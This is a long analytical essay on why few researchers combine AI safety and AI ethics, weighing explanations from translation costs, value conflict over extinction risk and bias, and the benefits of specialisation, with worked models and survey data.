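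Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. They also found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if researchers count only the harmless messages it blocks, because a system that barely reacts to a language blocks few harmless messages but also leaves its speakers unprotected from harmful ones.

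Their evidence for a common cause is incomplete. Most earlier studies of wrongful blocking concern dialects of English, while most studies of missed harm concern languages with little training data. In the new tests, only one system made both kinds of error most often in the same language. Two of the three researchers also work for a company, Tuteliq, though they tested no commercial products.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, plotted the concerns of both fields on one graph. They compared four language models with versions whose safeguards had been removed, in English and five other languages. One axis showed how much the safeguards reduced unsafe answers. The other showed how often another model judged the answer to a harmless question more helpful without the safeguards than with them. In most cases, speakers of other languages lost more helpfulness than English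 speakers, and many also got less protection. The comparison relied on machine-translated questions and on an AI judge, which may be better at judging English. But a graph like this would give the two researchers with the messaging filter the same results to argue about.

### Cooperating without a common language

Two older ideas from the study of science suggest that people can often work together without fully learning each other's fields. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared physics to a "trading zone", a place where peoples with different languages trade. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders could cooperate on particular tasks even when they disagreed about what their shared concepts ultimately meant. People who trade across languages often develop a pidgin, a simplified language with just enough words for the purpose. If they keep trading long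 enough, the pidgin can grow into a creole, a full language that children learn as their own.

The two researchers with the filter could get by with a pidgin of two terms, "wrongful block" and "missed message", and agree to count both for each group of speakers. They would not have to settle whether a wrongful block is a harm. The equivalent of a creole would be something like a joint doctoral programme, whose students would learn both ways of thinking from the start and not need to translate between them.

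In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the related idea of a boundary object in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley. The museum depended on professional zoologists, amateur collectors, trappers and administrators, who wanted different things from it. They could cooperate because they shared objects such as specimens, maps and standard forms for recording finds. Each group could use these objects in its own way, but they were stable enough for all the groups to recognise.

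The boundary object for the filter could be a set of test messages, each labelled as harmful or harmless and marked with its dialect. The safety researcher would use these messages to set the threshold, and the fairness researcher would use them to compare the groups. But a shared object can conceal a disagreement. If the annotators didn't know the dialect, both researchers would calculate their figures correctly from the same wrong labels.

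Galison, Star and Griesemer described cooperation among people who mostly remained specialists. If their ideas apply here, a good trading zone would produce more hybrid papers, like the one by Ben and the safety engineer, without producing more hybrid researchers, and it might reduce the need for such researchers.

### Five errors of abstraction

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to leave out. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "traps", errors that technical researchers can make when they simplify a social problem. Andrus and colleagues later applied all five to AI safety as well as to fair machine learning. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives short definitions of the traps, and each could occur with the filter.

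- **Framing:** failing to model the whole system in which fairness matters. The researchers might study the filter and ignore the moderators who hear appeals. If moderators restored standard English messages within an hour and dialect messages within a week, the real gap would be larger than 20 points suggests.
- **Portability:** reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't suit. A filter built for a children's game might block ordinary conversation on a support forum for abuse survivors.
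- **Formalism:** treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. Equal error rates would not give a blocked user a reason or a chance to object.
- **Ripple effects:** overlooking how a technology changes the people around it. If half the dialect speakers left the service, wrongful blocks of dialect messages would fall from 240 to about 120 without any improvement in the filter.
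- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best answer is technical. More moderators, or better tools for blocking strangers, might protect people more than any threshold would.

Andrus and colleagues recommend going through the errors in reverse, so that the first question is whether to build anything at all. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) goes further on the framing error, arguing that researchers commit it whenever they present fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. In the filter example, the choice between 3% and 10% of missed harm looks unavoidable only because the example treats the filter and its training data as fixed.

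Selbst and colleagues wrote mainly about fair machine learning, so these errors are no more typical of safety researchers than of technical fairness researchers. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) finds a similar divide over fairness. Software engineers tend to define it as a property they can verify in a system, while scholars in the humanities ask about the hierarchies around the system and whether anyone should build it. Much of the difficulty of translation therefore seems to come from differences between technical and social research, which also exist within AI ethics. An interpretability researcher may find a technical fairness paper easier to read than a sociologist at FAccT would.

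### Where the fields' topics overlap

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the topics the two fields study. The fields shared several, including interpretability, benchmark quality, governance, data transparency and changes in data after training. Other topics belonged almost entirely to one field. For example, only the ethics papers discussed designing systems with the people affected, while most methods for tracing a model's internal circuits appeared only in the safety papers.

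The fields overlap most directly on value alignment. Among the 59 critical bridging papers, which build something shared with the other field, 31% addressed moral reasoning and 25% addressed reward models, compared with about 10% for each topic among disengaged papers. The critical bridging papers typically apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as using a reward model to represent the values of different groups. But working on the same topic doesn't guarantee agreement, since both topics were also common among papers that attacked the other field.

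Researchers in both fields now study adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack, and the ethics conferences have published work on jailbreaks. But none of the critical bridging papers addressed it.

This pattern fits poorly with the translation explanation. Robustness researchers in both fields use similar mathematics, so they should find translation easy. Translation should be harder in work on values, which often requires philosophy as well as machine learning. If the difficulty of translation decided where the fields met, we would expect them to meet more often on robustness than on values.

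The explanation could still be right, for two reasons. Researchers can discuss whose values a model should follow without learning to train one, while a joint paper on robustness would need experiments that satisfied reviewers in both fields. The scoring may also have missed joint technical papers, because they seldom discuss anyone's positions. The robustness result is therefore weak evidence for or against the explanation.

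Concerns may also spread between the fields more easily than methods do. Critical bridging papers mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (47% against 35%). But methods for measuring and reducing unfairness were less common in all three of the rarer modes of engagement (18% to 25%) than in disengaged papers (30%). None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so they may be due to chance.

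### Different standards of evidence

Learning a method is easier for someone who believes it produces good evidence. Bo and colleagues asked the researchers in their survey how useful different methods would be for studying four risks from AI, including lost skills and human extinction. For each risk, they compared ratings of studies with people, such as testing a safeguard on users, with ratings of other methods, such as building an automated benchmark. Their model of the difference was roughly

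$$\text{preference for human studies} = 0.74 - 0.38L - 0.33F - 0.32T,$$

where $L$ is 1 for a low-risk scenario, $F$ is 1 for a future one and $T$ is 1 for a technical researcher, and each is otherwise 0. The comparison group is sociotechnical researchers. The coefficient for technical researchers, −0.32, was statistically significant (p = .017).

In the model, both sociotechnical and technical researchers favour human studies for a serious problem that already exists, with preferences of 0.74 and 0.42. For a future problem with lower risk, sociotechnical researchers are almost indifferent (0.03), and technical researchers favour other methods (−0.29). On this evidence, the two groups' disagreement about how much human studies add is fairly small.

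Some doubts were about quality. Interviewees criticised badly controlled experiments, vague measures of trust, and studies so slow that the model changes before they are finished. Other doubts came from unfamiliarity. One technical student suspected that qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale couldn't see how much they might learn from ten people. If Ana showed them her interviews with tenants, the student might ask why there were so few, and the researcher might ask whether she had asked the right questions.

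The ratings of barriers are more direct evidence for this explanation. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to do human studies at 1.9 out of 4 on average, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. The technical group rated it nearly as serious as lack of funding (2.1), but less serious than lack of time (2.7). Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups, so they had fewer colleagues who could teach them these methods.

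These results can't show whether people avoid human studies because they never learned to do them or chose technical work because they already preferred it. Since both safety and ethics include technical researchers, the coefficient measures a difference between kinds of training more than between the two fields.

### Where shared mathematics makes translation cheap

The main objection to the translation explanation is that parts of the two fields already share a language. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, is a good example. To find out whether dialect itself causes the filter to block messages, a fairness researcher could rewrite each message in both forms of English while keeping its meaning. She would then calculate

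$$P(\text{blocked} \mid do(A = 1)) - P(\text{blocked} \mid do(A = 0)),$$

where $A$ is 1 for the dialect version and 0 for the standard one, and $do$ means that the researcher sets $A$ herself instead of observing it. If the answer were 7 points, dialect alone would account for most of the original 10-point gap, and differences in what the two groups write about might explain the rest.

An interpretability researcher could use the same formula to study the filter's internals, with $A$ equal to 1 when she switched on an internal feature that seemed to represent the dialect and 0 when she switched it off. Either researcher could follow the other's experiment with very little help. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields also use other tools, including decision theory and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a system to decide differently.

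Shared notation has limits, though. A researcher can rewrite a message but can't change a person's race while leaving the rest of that person's life as it was, so it isn't clear what the formula would mean if $A$ stood for race. Two researchers could agree on every symbol and still disagree about whether they are calculating the right thing. The formula also wouldn't help them interview the people whose messages the filter had blocked.

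The objection is strongest for researchers who would combine interpretability or robustness with technical fairness, because they could use much of the same mathematics and software in both. If researchers who combine these areas turned out to be just as rare as other hybrid researchers, the cost of translation could not be the main reason.

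## The explanation from conflict over values and politics

According to the conflict explanation, people in AI safety and AI ethics disagree about which harms matter most, who may speak for the people harmed, and whether anyone should trust AI companies. Researchers from the two fields may therefore refuse to write a paper together even when they understand each other's mathematics, and someone who works in both fields risks losing the trust of each.

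Suppose a donor who worries about human extinction pays for Ana's work on language models. The tenants' association that has been finding people for her to interview learns who funds her and stops helping. Later she signs a public statement that calls talk of extinction a distraction, and two safety researchers who had planned to work with her lose interest. She now has fewer collaborators in either field than a specialist would, even though no committee has rejected her work.

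Unlike the careers and translation explanations, this one gives a reason why few researchers would combine safety and ethics in particular. But conflict can account for the shortage only if it is common or loud enough to change what researchers do, and if it started early enough to have caused it.

### What critics of AI safety object to

In a 2024 article, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that, in their view, carried eugenic ideas about intelligence into present-day AI. These include effective altruism, transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance human beings) and longtermism (which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people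 alive now). The article is the starting point for *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises as a claim about systems with undefined uses. Engineers show that a lift is safe by testing it against a stated load, but a system meant for everything has no comparable specification to test against. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks. A safety researcher could accept this argument and still reject their account of the history.

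*Whose Safety?*, which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the institute Data & Society, builds on the history and on the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class man, as if he represented all human beings. If she is right, people will tend to call a harm a "catastrophe" when it would affect him and "bias" when it happens to Black people, however severe it is.

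One of their examples is the frameworks in which AI companies say which dangers would make them add safeguards. Most have triggers for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results of ordinary use.

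They also found that 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. But they told the model that classified the abstracts not to count catastrophic risk on its own, so an abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic might not qualify. The gap therefore partly reflects the disagreement over what counts as harm. Their findings on race are harder to attribute to that disagreement. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, none names Black communities, and 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in safety terms.

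Selective quotation can make the two sides look further apart than they are. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, telling *Rolling Stone* that replacement by smarter machines is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. They leave out the end of his sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention.

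Critics also doubt AI companies' motives. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) lists ways that talk of extinction can serve companies, such as making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and drawing regulators away from present problems like copyright and surveillance. Some ethics researchers ask safety researchers to acknowledge that such talk is useful to companies, whether or not the risk is real.

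### How safety researchers answer

Many safety researchers think critics dismiss catastrophic risk without showing that it is small. They also consider it neglected, which is one reason their funders concentrate on it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Although this is an opinion rather than a measurement, it suggests the worry extends well beyond a fringe.

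The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article that answers a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI "doomsday", suggests a common argument: the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. If $p$ is the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

$$p \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000.$$

This is 8 million if $p$ is one in a thousand and 8 if $p$ is one in a billion. Two people with identical values could therefore rank the fields in opposite orders because they disagree about $p$. Critics object that nobody has the evidence to estimate $p$.

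Bristow and colleagues think the likelihood of AI escaping control is arguably a root of the whole dispute. But they also describe a difference in values that would remain even if both groups agreed on that likelihood. Safety researchers tend to add up harm across everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give more weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

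Safety researchers also complain that some critics use insults instead of arguments, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect" without considering what those models could do as parts of autonomous agents. The researchers have a point about capabilities, since the language models that sorted Silva's papers did a job that would have taken people months. But a system can be good at sorting abstracts without being able to threaten anyone, so this example is stronger evidence against the insult than for the extinction argument.

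In response to the charge of eugenic roots, Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label “TESCREAL” is informative. Other defenders say it groups distinct ideas together. An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. For example, fairness researchers use correlation and regression, which Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed while promoting eugenics.

Gebru and Torres could reply that nobody now uses regression to rank human worth, whereas people pursuing AGI still treat intelligence as a single scale with the best minds at the top. The charge is serious if that belief still guides safety researchers' work. It seems to fit some founders of the field better than it fits someone testing whether a filter resists attack, and very few of the safety papers in Silva's collection concern catastrophic risk.

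### The open letter of March 2023

The clearest public case of the conflict began in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the total later passed 30,000.

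The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru had written it with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and the four objected in a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March.

| Subject | The letter | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | "Powerful digital minds" that rival people | Exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and concentrated power |
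| Main remedy | A pause in training the most powerful systems | Disclosure of training data and model designs, and companies liable for what their systems produce |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not academics who depend on technology companies either; the people most affected should have a say |
| Marking synthetic media | Recommended | Agreed; the authors had proposed it in 2021 |
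| Society's task | To adapt to the disruption AI will cause | To regulate companies so that they build machines that work for people |

The two groups agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both wanted governments to constrain AI companies rather than let executives decide alone, so they could probably have written a joint letter on watermarking. But the reply treated the letter's good recommendations as less important than its "fearmongering and AI hype". It called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm, and expressed dismay that so many computing professionals had signed the letter.

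Funding ties added to the distrust. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Readers who already suspected that talk of extinction served rich technologists would have taken this as confirmation, even though the signatories were asking companies to pause AI development.

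Letters of this kind are difficult for researchers who partly agree with both sides. Such a researcher could sign the first document or share the second, but colleagues would have seen either choice as taking a side. Ana might have kept quiet, but that would not have helped her meet people in the other field.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

The reply called it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with imagined utopias or apocalypses. Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

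Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

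If the distraction argument were right, people who had read about extinction should have been less concerned about immediate harms than the control group. These were the differences:

| Belief about immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
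| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines changed nobody's mind, about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they adjusted the p-values in the table for the number of tests.

Six of the seven differences are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, so participants were paying attention. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

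People on the safety side were pleased with the result and sometimes overstated it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, called the distraction claim simply untrue and objected to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing the finding. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

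Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to distract anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

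### Whether it diverts money and research

Findings about the public don't show how funders and researchers divide their money and time. Participants in these experiments could give every risk a ten, but a funder with £100 million can't give that much to every field, and a researcher who spends a year on deception in language models has one year less to work on hiring software.

The argument about funding can also be true of ethics' share of the budget but false of the amount it receives. Suppose safety and ethics split a budget, and talk of extinction raises safety's share from 30% to 50% while helping to raise the total from £100 million to £150 million. A critic could say that ethics' share has fallen from 70% to 50%, while a safety researcher could say that its funding has risen from £70 million to £75 million. To know whether ethics was worse off, we would need to know what it would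 have received without the talk of extinction.

Silva's paper counts are better evidence of how researchers spend their time than the experiments are, although Silva and Oduro use the counts to argue that safety has overshadowed ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers at the ten conferences) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%) over the same period. If safety had been drawing large numbers of people out of ethics, the ethics share should have fallen.

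At the general conferences, the share for fairness and ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025, when safety reached 6.4%. Some young researchers who would once have chosen fairness may now be choosing safety, and ethics might have grown much faster without that competition. But the counts are consistent with safety having grown mostly by attracting people from elsewhere in machine learning.

The UK institute's decision in 2025 not to focus on bias is probably the best example of a government giving less attention to present harms, although the government justified the decision on grounds of security, not extinction risk.

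### How often papers confront the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%) in the mode they call radical confrontation. The difference is statistically significant (p < .001), but both shares are small. Even among papers that refer to the other field, only 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers confront it.

Small shares can still leave an impression. A safety researcher who read 50 of the ethics papers at random would have a chance of

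$$1 - (1 - 0.0148)^{50} \approx 53\%$$

of meeting at least one that confronted her field. For an ethics researcher reading 50 of the safety papers, the chance would be about 16%. Nobody reads at random, and an angry paper probably finds more readers than a dull one.

The label "radical confrontation" is harsher than the scoring behind it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as an attempt to discredit the other side, which can descend into personal attacks. But they put any paper with high engagement and low integration in this group, so a polite, well-argued objection would qualify. One of their examples is an ordinary argument about evidence, that people who fear losing control over AI assume it works better than deployed systems often do.

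The asymmetry also doesn't show that ethics researchers are more hostile. Papers that criticize institutions and ideas are normal at FAccT, where lawyers and social scientists publish, while most technical safety papers report experiments. A safety researcher who has a low opinion of fairness research can ignore it, and would then count as disengaged. To interpret the 1.48%, we would need to know how often ethics papers confront other targets, such as advertising companies or the police.

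The two fields' papers are closer in content than the word "confrontation" implies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how all 163 papers in the three rarer modes treated particular risks and remedies. The model labelled the treatment as endorsement in 71% of cases, conditional acceptance in 26% and disagreement in only 1.4%. The researchers did not check these labels against human judgements.

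Papers may be the wrong place to look for the conflict. The open letter, the reply and the article by Gebru and Torres all appeared outside FAccT and AIES, the only sources of the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where a researcher is likely to see the conflict at its worst.

### More than two camps

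In a paper revised in 2024, Bristow and colleagues argue against the stereotypes of two opposed camps. They list questions that divide people in other ways, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how far anyone can still change the direction of the technology. Nine such questions with only two answers each would allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations of views, and the two stereotypes account for two of them.

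Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when people's answers to different questions line up, so that knowing one lets you guess the rest. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting makes conflict worse because fewer people then agree with their opponents on anything. They also note that people on both the political left and right fear uncontrollable AI, which suggests that the sorting is incomplete. They believe most people in both fields would support working together on reasonable terms, but they cite no survey to show this.

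The philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception can help separate AI safety from the beliefs that critics dislike. A concept, such as justice, is a general idea that people share, and a conception is one detailed version of it. Somebody can reject a conception of safety built on colonising space and still want AI systems to be safe. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, gives a political example. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. Harris accepted the concept of safety but questioned whose safety the summit was meant to protect.

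If they are right, Ana's mixture of views is ordinary. That weakens the conflict explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people can act on a false stereotype. Bristow and colleagues also describe "pluralistic ignorance", in which everyone stays silent because they wrongly believe they are alone in their views. This could lead two fields full of moderate people to produce very few joint papers.

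Timing is a more serious problem for this explanation. Both the co-authorship gap and the lack of engagement appear in data that begin years before the 2023 letter. The tensions also predate the letter, but they only became prominent with the media coverage of 2023. In a blog post that OODA Loop republished in part, Bender objected to calling the dispute a "schism" because the word implies that a single community broke apart. The shared programme of the first AIES conference shows some early contact, but she seems to be right that most people in the two fields had never worked together. The conflict may have prolonged a separation that already existed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data include each paper's year, so someone could check whether bridging papers became rarer after March 2023.

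### Whether 2026 brought the sides closer

The serious AI incidents of 2026, and the calls that year to slow development, could have eased the dispute. When an AI system does damage that its developers didn't intend, both fields have a reason to study it, because people are already being harmed and the developers failed to control the system. But each field could also take the same incident as proof that it had been right. A safety researcher might see a warning of worse to come, while an ethics researcher might see a careless company that should pay for the damage.

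There is no good measurement of recent work yet, because the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cover stop in July 2025 and Silva's stop at the end of that year. The tone of recent work is mixed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for joint research, but Silva and Oduro's November 2026 paper is no more conciliatory than the 2023 reply. They mention calls to pause AGI development only in passing, and argue that fear of an apocalypse drives people to build AGI first. Another call to slow down gives critics who hold this view no reason to trust the people making it.

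Comparing the signatories of public letters about AI from 2023 and 2026 would be a quick way to test whether the two fields have moved closer. If more people who publish at FAccT now sign alongside safety researchers, the distance has shrunk, at least in public. Any change will take longer to appear in research papers, because those written after the incidents are only beginning to come out.

### Testimony about the cost of crossing over

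There is very little direct testimony from people who suffered for working in both fields. The published complaints come mostly from people within one field. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers feel colleagues have punished them socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith. They also report that some ethics researchers have suffered professionally for speaking about algorithmic harm, often at the hands of companies that now say they care about safety, but neither complaint is about working in both fields.

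The best indirect evidence is that Bristow and colleagues withheld names and sources. They thanked people from ethics, from alignment, from both and from neither, but named none of them "due to the sensitivity of the topic". They also withheld several references, partly to protect individuals. These include the source for their claim that the conflict affects how far people can trust each other and collaborate, so readers can't check that claim without writing to them. Their caution suggests they expected trouble for somebody, though it doesn't show that anyone had already faced any.

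Some researchers also openly work across both fields and seem to do well. Kasirzadeh, who has argued for years that the fields should engage with each other, holds positions at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. But these successful researchers are easier to find than people who considered joint work and decided against it, because that decision leaves no paper to count.

A short anonymous survey could reach some of those people. It would ask researchers whether they would write a paper with someone from the other field and how they think most of their colleagues would react. If most were willing but expected disapproval, the obstacle would be a mistaken belief about colleagues, which the survey's results could help correct. If most were unwilling, the conflict explanation would be much stronger than the published evidence suggests.

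## The view that specialisation is sensible

Defenders of specialisation doubt that having more hybrid researchers would be better. People who blame the shortage on funders, hiring committees, jargon or quarrels usually assume that it would. The defenders argue that specialists produce more, that researchers in independent fields catch each other's errors, and that joint work lets the richer field absorb the poorer one or benefit from its good reputation. They can add that some hybrid work already exists under other labels. If they are right, a supervisor who tells Ana to choose between research on language models and research on tenants is giving her good advice.

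### What two years of training cost

Suppose Ana has a ten-year research career and spends two years of it learning her second field, during which she produces nothing. A specialist has ten productive years and she has eight. To match the specialist, each of her years must be worth at least 10/8, or 1.25, times as much. For a career of $T$ years that includes $c$ years of training, the break-even value is

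$$m = \frac{T}{T - c}.$$

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| Ten-year career, two years of training, no output during training | 1.25 |
| Thirty-year career | 1.07 |
| Only the next five years count | 1.67 |
| One year of training is enough | 1.11 |
| Half a specialist's output during training | 1.13 |
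| Each year of research raises later output by 5%, but training doesn't | 1.32 |

A safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world within five years therefore has a much better reason not to retrain than a fairness researcher who expects to audit hiring software for thirty years. The one-year figure might be right for an interpretability researcher who takes up technical fairness, since she already knows much of the mathematics. The loss of output may also be smaller than a fifth. The interdisciplinary scientists in Leahey and colleagues' study published only about 8% fewer articles, though the study didn't measure how much output researchers lose by learning a second field.

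Ana's years are worth more only if she answers questions that specialists couldn't, however many papers she publishes. People will disagree about how much those answers matter, and someone who cares only about preventing extinction would see almost no value in her interviews.

Cooperation is also an alternative to retraining. Ben and the safety engineer skipped the two years of training, but they spend part of their time explaining things to each other. If this takes a share $h$ of their working time, each has $10(1-h)$ productive years, compared with eight for a hybrid researcher. For work of equal quality, retraining is better only if $h$ is above 20%.

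But a hybrid researcher can also help specialists cooperate. If her own work is worth no more per year than theirs, she breaks even when

$$8(1 + kg) = 10,$$

where $k$ is the number of colleagues she helps and $g$ is the share by which each becomes more productive. Five colleagues who each gain 5% would be enough. This is a good reason to have a few hybrid researchers, but not a reason for everyone to retrain.

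### Problems that might repay the training

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify five problems that researchers from both fields could study together: what evaluations of AI systems can prove, how safeguards interfere with each other, who should control openly released models, how groups of AI systems fail together, and how the public can oversee developers that are racing each other.

Conflicts between safeguards seem most likely to justify combining the two fields. One cited paper proves that it is harder for a system to learn both robustly and privately than to learn in only one of these ways. A robustness specialist and a privacy specialist could therefore both succeed and still have no way to build a system with both properties. Anyone who studies such conflicts has to understand how each safeguard works and whom its failures hurt.

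The case is weaker for evaluations. Of the 163 papers that engage with the other field or integrate its concerns, about three-quarters of those from each field discuss whether safety claims rest on good evidence. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect truthfulness inside a model may instead detect something simpler, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The two fields reached similar criticisms with little contact, so specialists can evidently make considerable progress on their own. Public oversight may need expertise in law and policy more than in a second technical field.

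Only six of the 163 papers discuss how AI systems fail collectively. This fits the best objection to the productivity argument, which is that problems at the boundary go unstudied because no specialist has a reason to take them on. A gap in the literature doesn't prove that a problem is important, but neglecting the boundary can do harm. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, where researchers built methods on the assumption that explanations help people work with AI. Later studies found that explanations can make people rely too much on a system and make worse decisions. A researcher who could both build the methods and test them on people might have discovered this sooner.

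### Whether separate fields catch each other's errors

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to share problems, but they concede that joining the two communities or their worldviews "might not be feasible or desirable". Separate communities can follow independent lines of inquiry that forcing them together would weaken.

Philosophers of science have modelled the benefits of dividing a research community between methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They could use X-ray crystallography, the more promising method, or build models by guesswork. If every chemist sensibly chooses the more promising method, the community fails whenever only guesswork would have worked.

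In one version of the model, the chance that method $i$ succeeds with $n$ workers is

$$p_i(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is its chance with unlimited workers and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, $k$ is 0.2, and the two methods have $p$ values of 0.6 and 0.3. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance of success is 59%. If 12 use crystallography and 8 build models, it rises to 79%, on Kitcher's simplifying assumption that both methods can't work.

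The model assumes that nobody combines the methods, so it cannot show that a community made up only of specialists is best. If we add a combined method with the same $k$ and only a 7% chance of success with unlimited workers, the community does slightly better by moving one of the 20 chemists to it. Having a few hybrids would then be better than having none, at least before counting the time and effort of retraining.

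Kitcher's chemists also share one goal, so if one method fails, the other can still reach it. But safety and ethics researchers mostly ask different questions. If nobody learns to control a powerful AI system, progress on fair hiring software won't make up for that.

Kitcher also shows that a community can fail to adopt a method even when everyone would benefit if several members switched to it at once. If the method needs a critical mass of people, a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, so nobody switches. Hybrid research could be rare for the same reason, because a lone hybrid researcher has few colleagues who can review her work or build on it. Its rarity is therefore not evidence that specialising is best.

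Separation can also stop errors from spreading. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favour the new treatment test it. It is better, but both get discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. Once all four have seen both results, even the most hopeful researcher puts the probability at 0.46, and they abandon the better treatment for good. If she had seen only her own result, she would have put it at about 0.56 and run another test. In computer simulations, Zollman found that groups with fewer links between researchers reached the truth more often, but more slowly.

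*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran these simulations under a wider range of conditions. Less contact helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good, as in Zollman's simulations, where they succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. When the question was easier, less contact just slowed everyone down. Whether a filter blocks dialect speakers is an easy question because a large test can settle it. How likely AI is to escape human control is a much harder question, so isolation might be more useful there.

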